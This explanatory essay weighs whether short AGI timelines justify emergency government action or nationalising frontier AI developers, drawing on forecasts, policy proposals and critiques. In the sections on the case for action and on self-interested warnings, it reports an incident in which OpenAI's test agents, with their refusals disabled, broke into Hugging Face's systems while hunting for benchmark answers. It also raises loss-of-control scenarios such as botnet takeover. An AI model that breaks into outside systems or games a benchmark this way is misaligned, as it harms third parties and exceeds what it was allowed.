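# Short AGI timelines, emergency government action and the nationalisation of AI development

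## What the two questions ask and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some researchers and the heads of several companies trying to build AGI expect it within a few years. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Among the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which are in the private sector.

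Governments therefore face two questions. The first is whether the expectation of AGI within a few years justifies emergency action, meaning measures faster or stronger than ordinary law-making allows. The second is whether a state should take over the development of the most capable AI systems, either by nationalising the companies or by running its own project. A person can consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other.

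### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasts vary with them. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) describes AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets a higher bar, defining it as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A system that writes software and drafts contracts as well as professionals do could meet the first definition but not the second, if it fell short of people in some other kind of thinking. People who disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 may just have different systems in mind.

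Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some writers use the word more loosely, for anything above human level, as in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) reserves it for systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused mainly on the risk of catastrophe from AI.

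Many of those who expect superintelligence soon after AGI think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress may accelerate. This comes in degrees, and a developer whose engineers use AI to write code already has a little of it. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the full form as a model building its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor building the next one in the same way. He thinks this does not exist yet but could in the near future.

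A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Because nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates, though people tend to state timelines as single dates. If T is the date of arrival, the timeline is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that AGI has arrived by date t. The median, which headlines usually report, is only one point on this curve, the date at which F(t) reaches one half.

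The difference matters for policy. Suppose two forecasters both give 2036 as their median, but the first sees a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and the second sees a 25% chance, because she thinks recursive self-improvement will either start soon or stall for a long time. A minister deciding whether to act this year needs to know the chance that AGI arrives before ordinary legislation could take effect, rather than the median, and the forecasters' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of five. A timeline is "short" when most of its probability falls within about five years. Neither forecaster has a short timeline by that standard, though the second might well favour urgent measures.

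Published forecasts seldom give a full probability distribution. Barnett and Scher say that AI smarter than the smartest humans might come in the 2020s or 2030s, but they don't say how likely it is at different points in that range. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They describe this view as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. Someone could accept that median and still see a real chance of a much faster outcome.

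### What makes an action an emergency action

Emergency action differs from ordinary government in three ways. It takes days or weeks, while a statute or a new rule may take a year or more. Officials use wider powers than they do in normal times, or stretch existing powers to serve new purposes. They also act without some of the votes, hearings or consultations that would otherwise come first.

These features concern the route, and a measure taken by that route can be mild or severe. The 2023 US executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. As The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts, the order used the DPA to make developers share information with the government. This was a mild measure taken by an emergency route. Amodei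 has proposed nearly the reverse, a statute passed in the usual way that would let regulators block a model outright.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan use a related idea, "extraordinary" intervention, which they treat as a spectrum with three factors. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and if it bypasses normal government through means such as emergency declarations or executive orders. Only the third factor is a mark of emergency action. A licensing law that Congress had debated for two years would not be an emergency measure, but it could still rank high on their spectrum because it would be precautionary and would fall on toolmakers instead of criminals.

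Emergency action can aim to restrain AI or to accelerate it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects acceleration. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicts that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power while the leading companies merge their efforts. His model is the spring of 2020, when Congress committed more than a tenth of GDP to the pandemic within weeks. Barnett and Scher want governments to restrain AI by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development worldwide, and later using it for a halt that might last decades. Building the switch is the urgent part of their plan, because the halt must wait for political will.

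### Four pairs of answers

Aschenbrenner comes closest to answering yes to both questions. His main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that there will be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls such a project the only sane option, so it seems fair to count him as an advocate.

Barnett and Scher answer yes to the first question and no to the second. They think AGI may be close and call for urgent action, but they consider a US national project one of the courses of action that carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

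The opposite pair is less familiar. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning both companies into public agencies if they fail in the financial markets. The proposal doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI, since investor confidence could collapse even if AGI were fifty years away, and they call the goal of replacing humans with AGI "fanciful". Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for nationalisation without waiting for a market failure, arguing that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction.

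The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* answers no to both questions. The institute, a free-market think tank, considers both nationalisation and global bans on AI development extreme, and prefers broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan also reject drastic intervention, but they would focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their argument concerns restrictions on what companies may release, not public ownership.

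### The scale of state control

The second question is not really a yes-or-no question, because "taking over" covers a range of arrangements. The Cairo Review describes an escalation that starts with visibility, moves through conditional permission and operational integration, and ends with "hard" nationalisation. The range also includes part ownership and a single state project.

| Step | Who owns the company | Who decides on release | Who bears the cost |
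|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Private investors | The company | Mostly the company; the state pays its own testers |
| Conditional permission to train or release | Private investors | The company, subject to a regulator's veto | The company, including sales lost to delay |
| Priority access and classified work | Private investors | The company for commercial models, the government for classified ones | The government as customer; other customers may have to wait |
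| Part ownership | Investors and the state together | Whoever has the votes, or a special veto | Investors and taxpayers, who also share any gains |
| Full nationalisation | The state | A public agency or board | Taxpayers, including any compensation to the old owners |
| Single state project | The state, or private firms under contract | The government | Taxpayers, and developers who lose the right or the means to compete |

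Reporting and testing give the state only knowledge. The 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, developers had to notify the government of plans to train such models, outline their safeguards and disclose the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. They did not have to run any particular test. These duties lapsed when the order was reversed in January 2025. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord, a weaker version of the same step. AP reports that internal and external auditors would assess safety under the accord.

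Conditional permission gives the state a veto. Under Amodei's proposal, as Portfolio summarises it, regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model above certain capability thresholds if safeguards were inadequate, even if nobody had identified an immediate danger. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop further capabilities, and the authorities could extend the wait considerably. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision. The companies would still choose what to build and would keep the profits.

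Priority access changes what the company does with its staff and computers. The Cairo Review lists classified development, secure facilities for selected models, dependence on defence contracts and government direction of computing capacity. The government and the company can arrange most of this by agreement. Agreement can fail, as it did in 2026 when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over military uses of the company's models. The government might then use the DPA to compel a company, though how far the act reaches is disputed.

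Part ownership can range from small stakes without votes to a majority holding that would let the state appoint the board. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, has small, non-voting stakes in mind.

Full nationalisation moves the whole company into public ownership, but several public developers could still exist side by side. Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that invents products would resemble a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the part that runs the computers would resemble a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges.

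A single state project removes that plurality. Hastings-Woodhouse places it at the extreme end of the spectrum, where the government centralises AGI development in one programme under its direct control. Even this might not require the state to buy or seize anything. She suggests that the president could use the DPA to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, but notes that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Several countries could also sponsor a project together, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares corporate and national projects with a US-led partnership of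 allied states and companies.

The steps are ordered by how much control the government has, so the last step can involve less public ownership than the one before it. A government can also combine steps or skip some. For example, it could buy shares without having any power to license models.

### Why ownership and control come apart

Ownership is a legal title that carries a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote on who runs it. Control is the power to decide which models a developer trains, who may use them, when the public gets them, and who holds their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Cairo Review treats control as the real subject of the nationalisation debate and formal seizure as the extreme case.

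A state can own part of an AI company without controlling it. Kalash would place public shares in a separate fund, cap or suspend their voting rights, and give the government no special power over what a model produces. Taxpayers would share in the profits, and the company's managers would still make decisions about releases.

A government can also control a company while owning very little of it. The Trump administration has a special stake in U.S. Steel, and R Street Institute reports that the administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That power would normally be expected to require a majority holding, but here it came from a veto attached to a small one. Under conditional permission, a regulator can keep a model off the market without owning any shares. According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese state steers private AI companies through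 registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has little need to seize them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that governments follow the same pattern with military technologies generally, taking control of the strategic uses and leaving the underlying science unowned. Encryption fits this pattern less well, because the US government also tried to restrict civilian use and, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall, eventually had to back down.

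AI widens the gap between legal ownership and actual control for two reasons. First, model weights are easy to copy, and anyone who copies them has the model, so a government could own every share in a developer and still lose exclusive control of its best system in one theft. Second, developers commonly train and run their models on other companies' machines, so a cloud provider that hosts a model has some say over its release, whoever owns the developer.

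Nationalisation is the transfer of a company, or of control over its assets, from private owners to the state. Soft nationalisation is state control over what a privately owned developer may build, release or refuse. The Cairo Review uses the term in roughly this sense, but R Street Institute uses it for public equity stakes and profit-sharing, which is nearly the opposite. Kalash broadens "nationalisation" itself to include subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and by that definition he concludes that it has already begun. The Cairo Review also considers soft nationalisation to be under way in the United States. Neither Kalash nor the Cairo Review means that the US government has taken over a frontier developer.

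## The case for emergency action if AGI is a few years away

The case for emergency action compares two speeds, how fast AI may advance and how fast governments usually work. Few advocates spell out every step, but most of their arguments fit this form:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. If governments are unprepared when it arrives, the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Ordinary law-making takes longer than a few years to put working safeguards in place.
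4. Preparations that begin only after AGI arrives will come too late.
5. So governments should act now, and faster than they usually do.

The conclusion also requires that some available measure would reduce the danger enough to justify the burden it imposes. A government could accept the first four statements and still do nothing if it believed that every available measure would fail, be too burdensome or make matters worse. This premise is missing from the list, and advocates often leave it unstated, but it is probably the weakest point in the argument.

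### Which premises the advocates rely on

Amodei relies mainly on the first and third premises, that AGI may be near and that law is slow. In January 2026, Semafor reported, he argued that powerful, world-transforming AI could be two years away. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should agree on standards in parallel with legislation.

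In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for thinking the harm could be severe. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI intruded into outside companies' systems without authorisation. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, with aims as far from what their developers intended, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to grow from there. The world could recover from a disaster of that size, so the example supports urgency better than it supports the claim of irreversible harm.

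Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, relies less on AGI being near. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he says that many leading researchers think AGI could be a few years or a decade away, but he allows that obstacles might delay it by decades. He appeals instead to the precautionary principle, by which a plausible catastrophe deserves attention even when nobody can show that it is likely. To show how severe the harm could be, he cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine learning researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. He also thinks the checks needed to stop any person, company or government from misusing superintelligence could take years to develop, negotiate and implement.

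In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and many colleagues (2026) have since replaced AGI in the first premise with an event that might come earlier, the point when AI systems do most AI research. Their co-authors include Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI research might be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. If so, the deadline for government preparation falls before AGI.

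Chan and colleagues estimate that if the returns to AI research stayed near recent estimates after full automation, and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, a bill that spent a year in Congress would become law after roughly ten years' worth of progress at today's rate. They warn that the estimate rests on limited data and simplified assumptions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also finds researchers still divided on the timelines and on whether such an explosion is possible.

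The fourth premise, that late preparation fails, is strongest where safeguards are physical, so it is more convincing for biological threats than for cyberattacks. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. The gap between attack and defence may be smaller in computer security, where both could move at the speed of AI.

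Congress passed pandemic spending quickly in 2020, but the danger was visible by then. Ordinary law-making seems slow until a crisis begins, so that example offers little reassurance if the fourth premise is right.

### The lead-time argument

By the same reasoning, some campaigners for a pause would plan for the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, and count back from that. They say the median forecast is the wrong date to plan for, because a government that has its safeguards ready on that date has accepted an even chance of being late.

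A forecast supports emergency action, and not just an early start, when building safeguards by the ordinary route would take longer than the time left. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2036, and safeguards take three years to build. A government planning for 2036 can wait until 2033 to start, but one planning for 2030 must start by 2027. If the safeguards would take five years by the ordinary route, the government planning for 2030 should have started in 2025, and must now find a faster route or accept more risk.

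Planning for an unlikely early date is a normal precaution. Engineers build flood walls for a flood much higher than the one they expect in a typical year, but they can consult long records of past floods, and forecasters have no such record for the early arrival of AGI. Some sceptics would put the chance of AGI within the next decade far below 1%, which would place the 10% date, by which AGI has a one-in-ten chance of having arrived, well beyond that decade. A forecasting question may also define AGI as a system that passes a short list of tests, and such a system might be unable to do the research or cause the harm that worries the campaigners. Any weakness in the estimate of the 10% date also weakens a rule based on it.

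Bengio's essay shows how the rule applies in practice. He wrote it soon after OpenAI revealed its o1 model in September 2024, and he cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where over 20% predicted AGI before 2027. If we read that as a probability, the 10% date was at most a little over two years away. Several of the institutions he proposed could not have been ready by then, so under the rule governments were already late.

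Defenders of the rule reply that a sceptic does not have to believe in short timelines to act on them. A commenter in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, claims to be very sceptical of what AI companies say about AGI, but thinks it poor judgement to put the chance of superintelligence by 2028 below 10%. The commenter calls that "risk enough" for decisive, immediate action. But whether a 10% chance justifies such action also depends on how much the action would help and what its downsides are.

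### A worked example

A simple inequality brings those quantities in. A government should take an emergency measure if

p × q × r × L > C

where p is the chance that AGI arrives before ordinary law takes effect, q is the chance of catastrophe if it arrives and finds governments unprepared, r is the share of that risk which the measure removes, L is the loss in a catastrophe and C is the cost of the measure. The left side is the loss that the measure can be expected to prevent.

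With illustrative values of p = 0.3, q = 0.05 and r = 0.1, which don't come from any forecast, the chance of an unprepared catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%. The measure cuts that chance by a tenth, or 0.15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.15% of L. If L is $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output, the measure is worth up to $150 billion.

| Illustrative case | p | q | r | Expected benefit as a share of L | Benefit if L is $100 trillion |
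|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15% | $150 billion |
| Early AGI is ten times less likely | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.015% | $15 billion |
| Catastrophe is also five times less likely | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.003% | $3 billion |
| The measure adds to the risk | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.15% | −$150 billion |
| The measure adds to the risk and early AGI is twice as likely | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.3% | −$300 billion |

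Even a modest belief in short timelines justifies cheap measures. The reader in the third row, who doubts both early AGI and catastrophe, should still pay for a reporting rule that costs a few hundred million dollars, provided it removes a tenth of the risk.

The inequality also shows the problem with a fixed 10% threshold. Action is justified when p exceeds C ÷ (q × r × L). With q and r as above, that threshold is 10% only for a measure that costs 0.05% of L. Cheaper measures are justified at lower probabilities and more expensive ones require higher probabilities, so a single date cannot be right for both reporting rules and shutdowns.

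If r is negative, the measure increases the danger. The left side is then below zero, so the government should refuse the measure even if it is free. Doubling p in the last row would double the expected damage, just as it doubles the expected benefit when r is positive. Anyone who thinks a measure is harmful should therefore oppose it more strongly the sooner they expect AGI.

Several supporters of action describe ways in which r could be negative. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Bengio thinks that racing to AGI ahead of adversaries could greatly increase the risk to democracy and the risk of AI escaping human control, which would count against emergency action that speeds up AI development. The sign of r may also be uncertain. If a measure has a 70% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and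 a 30% chance of increasing it by a fifth, the average r is 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.01. The measure is still worth taking, but only at up to a tenth of the original price.

L is hard to set because there is no agreed money value for human extinction. If L is large enough, almost any cost looks acceptable as long as r is even slightly above zero. The argument then depends entirely on the sign of r, the quantity people know least about.

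The size of r can also change with time. Amodei says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks studying today's models would be worth the time, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, acting as early as possible is not always best.

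### Calls for emergency powers

People who demand government action on AI often sound alike, but some want a government to learn more, build tools and write plans, while others want it to take or create powers that it does not normally have. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is the best-known example of the second kind. Harris, Harris and Beall, who worked for the safety company Gladstone AI, wrote this action plan for the US State Department, with a disclaimer that it did not reflect the department's views. According to VentureBeat, the work began in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including executives at AI companies and national security officials.

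Because lawmaking is slow, the plan put temporary measures first. According to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), the government would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. It would use the time gained to build basic oversight and strengthen its own capacity. It would then create a new regulatory agency and a domestic legal regime, and finally extend that regime to other countries.

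The plan also called for defined emergency powers to let the executive branch respond to dangerous, fast-moving AI incidents. Congress could define such powers through ordinary legislation, years before anyone used them. Using them would be emergency action, and the record of powers granted this way is part of the case against such action.

The LessWrong commenter who thinks a 10% chance is risk enough goes further, saying that a government that believed the companies would nationalise or ban AGI development. Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" proposal falls between preparing to act and using government power.

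### Calls for preparation

Most of the prominent appeals of 2026 ask for less than Gladstone did. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodei, Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta were among them. The signatories say that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. The statement asks for the option to gain time, and Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* stresses that it neither calls for a pause nor proposes slowing today's models.

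This argument rests on the fourth premise, that late preparation fails. In a comment reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, argues that nobody can reliably build such mechanisms during a crisis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that without groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means. On this view, preparation is partly a substitute for emergency powers, since a government with a tested plan has less reason to improvise.

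The statement's signatories disagree a good deal. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed with the warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse." The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to panic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. OpenAI endorsed the idea for "some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The statement is good evidence that insiders take rapid acceleration seriously, but much weaker evidence that they agree on what governments should do.

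Chan and colleagues offer a fuller programme. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, through standard reports and perhaps through auditors inside the companies. They also want ways to constrain an acceleration, such as safety requirements for continued development and the option to pause particular workloads in data centres, and emergency plans to prepare society for labour disruption, international instability and loss of control over AI. A summary by GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, includes a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities. The proposal is to make these preparations in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

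The same inequality shows why it can be worthwhile to prepare a measure but wait to activate it. Suppose a measure costs 0.3% of L. On the starting figures its benefit is only 0.15% of L, so a government should not take it now. But suppose there is a one-in-three chance that evidence in a year's time will raise p from 0.3 to 0.9, and that otherwise p will fall to zero. With p at 0.9, the benefit is 0.45% of L, which exceeds the cost. Having the measure ready is therefore worth one third of the difference between 0.45% and 0.3%, or 0.05% of L. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that the evidence arrives early enough to use. If an acceleration comes without clear warning in time, the option has no value and the government must again choose between acting now and not acting.

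Visibility matters so much to Chan and colleagues because the relevant evidence lies mostly inside the companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. A reporting rule may do little to reduce risk directly, but other measures depend on the reported information to trigger them.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States might start with domestic regulation and extend it abroad later. A common objection is that this would give China the lead. They reply that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate and less valuable ones to steal. They call the proposals tentative, having spent "the better part of a week" on them.

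### Appeals and pauses by the companies

In his September appeal, Amodei calls for pacing, which he distinguishes from a halt to training or technical progress. Besides the evaluators inside each company, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could act alone only on the evaluators, and it committed to them at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the appeal, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give little protection against systems that companies use internally.

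By November Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants ordinary legislation passed urgently, but as he points out himself, legislatures are slow.

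Companies can stop much faster. Altman said the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported at the end of that month. The pause was a real restraint and needed no new law, but OpenAI chose its scope and could end it at will. A company that pauses alone also falls behind its rivals. One company's pause doesn't resolve the prisoner's dilemma, because each company still does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down.

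Voluntary promises also leave the company to decide what counts as keeping them. In November Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says the companies have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The people who warn of an acceleration also have a commercial interest, because they run the companies that are causing it, and some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public offering. That interest does not make the warning false, but it is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

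Governments have been less receptive than the companies. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Clark still argued the first premise in October, telling economists, bankers and policymakers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok to expect significant, rapid change, in a speech printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). The US and Chinese governments have both begun to act on only one item on the advocates' list, a modest preparatory measure that would give them a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other.

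## The case against emergency action on the strength of a forecast

A government can accept that AGI may be a few years away and still refuse to treat the forecast as an emergency. Some critics think even very capable AI would change society slowly. Others distrust the companies that give the warning, or the government that would act on it. Some fear that hurried measures would make the danger worse.

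### Slow effects from fast progress

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people usually treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. A breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades however fast methods improve.

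Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around the production line and changed how they organised and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

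Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the health software company Epic predicted sepsis well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already suspected an infection.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because forecasters lack the records that insurers use to price a risk. This is a fair criticism of anyone who states the chance of disaster to the nearest percentage point. But a government can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate the risk, because doing nothing is sensible only if the risk is small enough.

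The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, tested the theory against another year of evidence. He agreed with its economic claims, since growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. He disagreed about safety, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that their developers do not foresee.

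In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have made these programs core tools of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. But they think freely available models trail the best by only a few months, so restricting the best models gains little time, and that governments should use that time to strengthen defences.

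The concession narrows the argument a good deal. Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment, but the case for emergency action rests mainly on the risk of attacks and loss of control, which depends much less on diffusion.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies most directly. It predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce systems capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A developer that uses AI for its own research does not need customers or approval from hospital regulators, so it skips most of the slow stages. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that risks come much more from deployment than from development. The July 2026 incident counts against that answer, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. But the incident does not show that self-improvement will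 take off, and the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range, 10 years, is twice as long as a short timeline.

### Warnings from interested parties

Some critics discount the warnings of company heads because of their commercial interest. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* warned in about 20,000 words of dangers including uncontrolled superintelligence, bioterrorism and authoritarian takeover. Transformer published a sceptical response, *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Even the July incident aroused suspicion. *The first known runaway AI agent*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson whose title asked whether the incident was "a very bad marketing stunt".

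The more likely a company is to warn of a danger that isn't real, the more an official should discount its warning. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and believes the company would have a 90% chance of warning about it if it were real and an 80% chance if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise her estimate only to about 11%. If an independent tester had a 90% chance of giving the same warning if the danger were real but only a 10% chance if it were not, the tester's warning should raise her estimate to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that discounting a self-interested warning returns the official roughly to her original estimate and gives her no reason to go below it.

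By this standard, the July incident is better evidence than a chief executive's essay. Elcomsoft, a security software company, recounts that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. OpenAI had switched off the model's refusals of cyberattack requests for an internal benchmark, and the agent had gone looking for the benchmark's answers. A marketing stunt is an unlikely explanation, because Hugging Face had no obvious reason to advertise OpenAI's products and the admission exposed OpenAI to blame.

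It is less clear how much we can learn about AGI from the incident. As Willison relates, Alderson points out that Hugging Face runs untrusted models and code from strangers as part of its business, which gives an attacker unusually many ways in. A break-in there is therefore weaker evidence about well-protected targets. After OpenAI published two technical reports on the attack, Kahn (2026) argued in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that all companies should rethink how they secure AI agents. This is sound advice whether or not AGI is near.

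The objection that people making claims about AI stand to gain from them is strongest against forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because nobody can check a forecast before its date. It is weakest against claims about what existing systems have done, since outsiders can investigate an event such as an intrusion after it happens. The objection supports giving independent testers access to the companies, which many who want emergency action also favour.

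### Powers that outlast the emergency

Distrust of emergency powers has a long legal history. In 1952 the US Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the nation's steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to limit such powers. Under the act, a president who declares an emergency can use powers that Congress has written into many other laws. The declaration expires after a year unless the president extends it.

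In *One Emergency After Another*, the legal researcher Ben Diamond (2026) says that nearly 100 of these provisions require only a declaration of emergency. A president can use one of them without showing that it is related to the emergency.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress must now pass a measure that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every senator votes, 34 of them can sustain the veto and keep the emergency in force, even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it.

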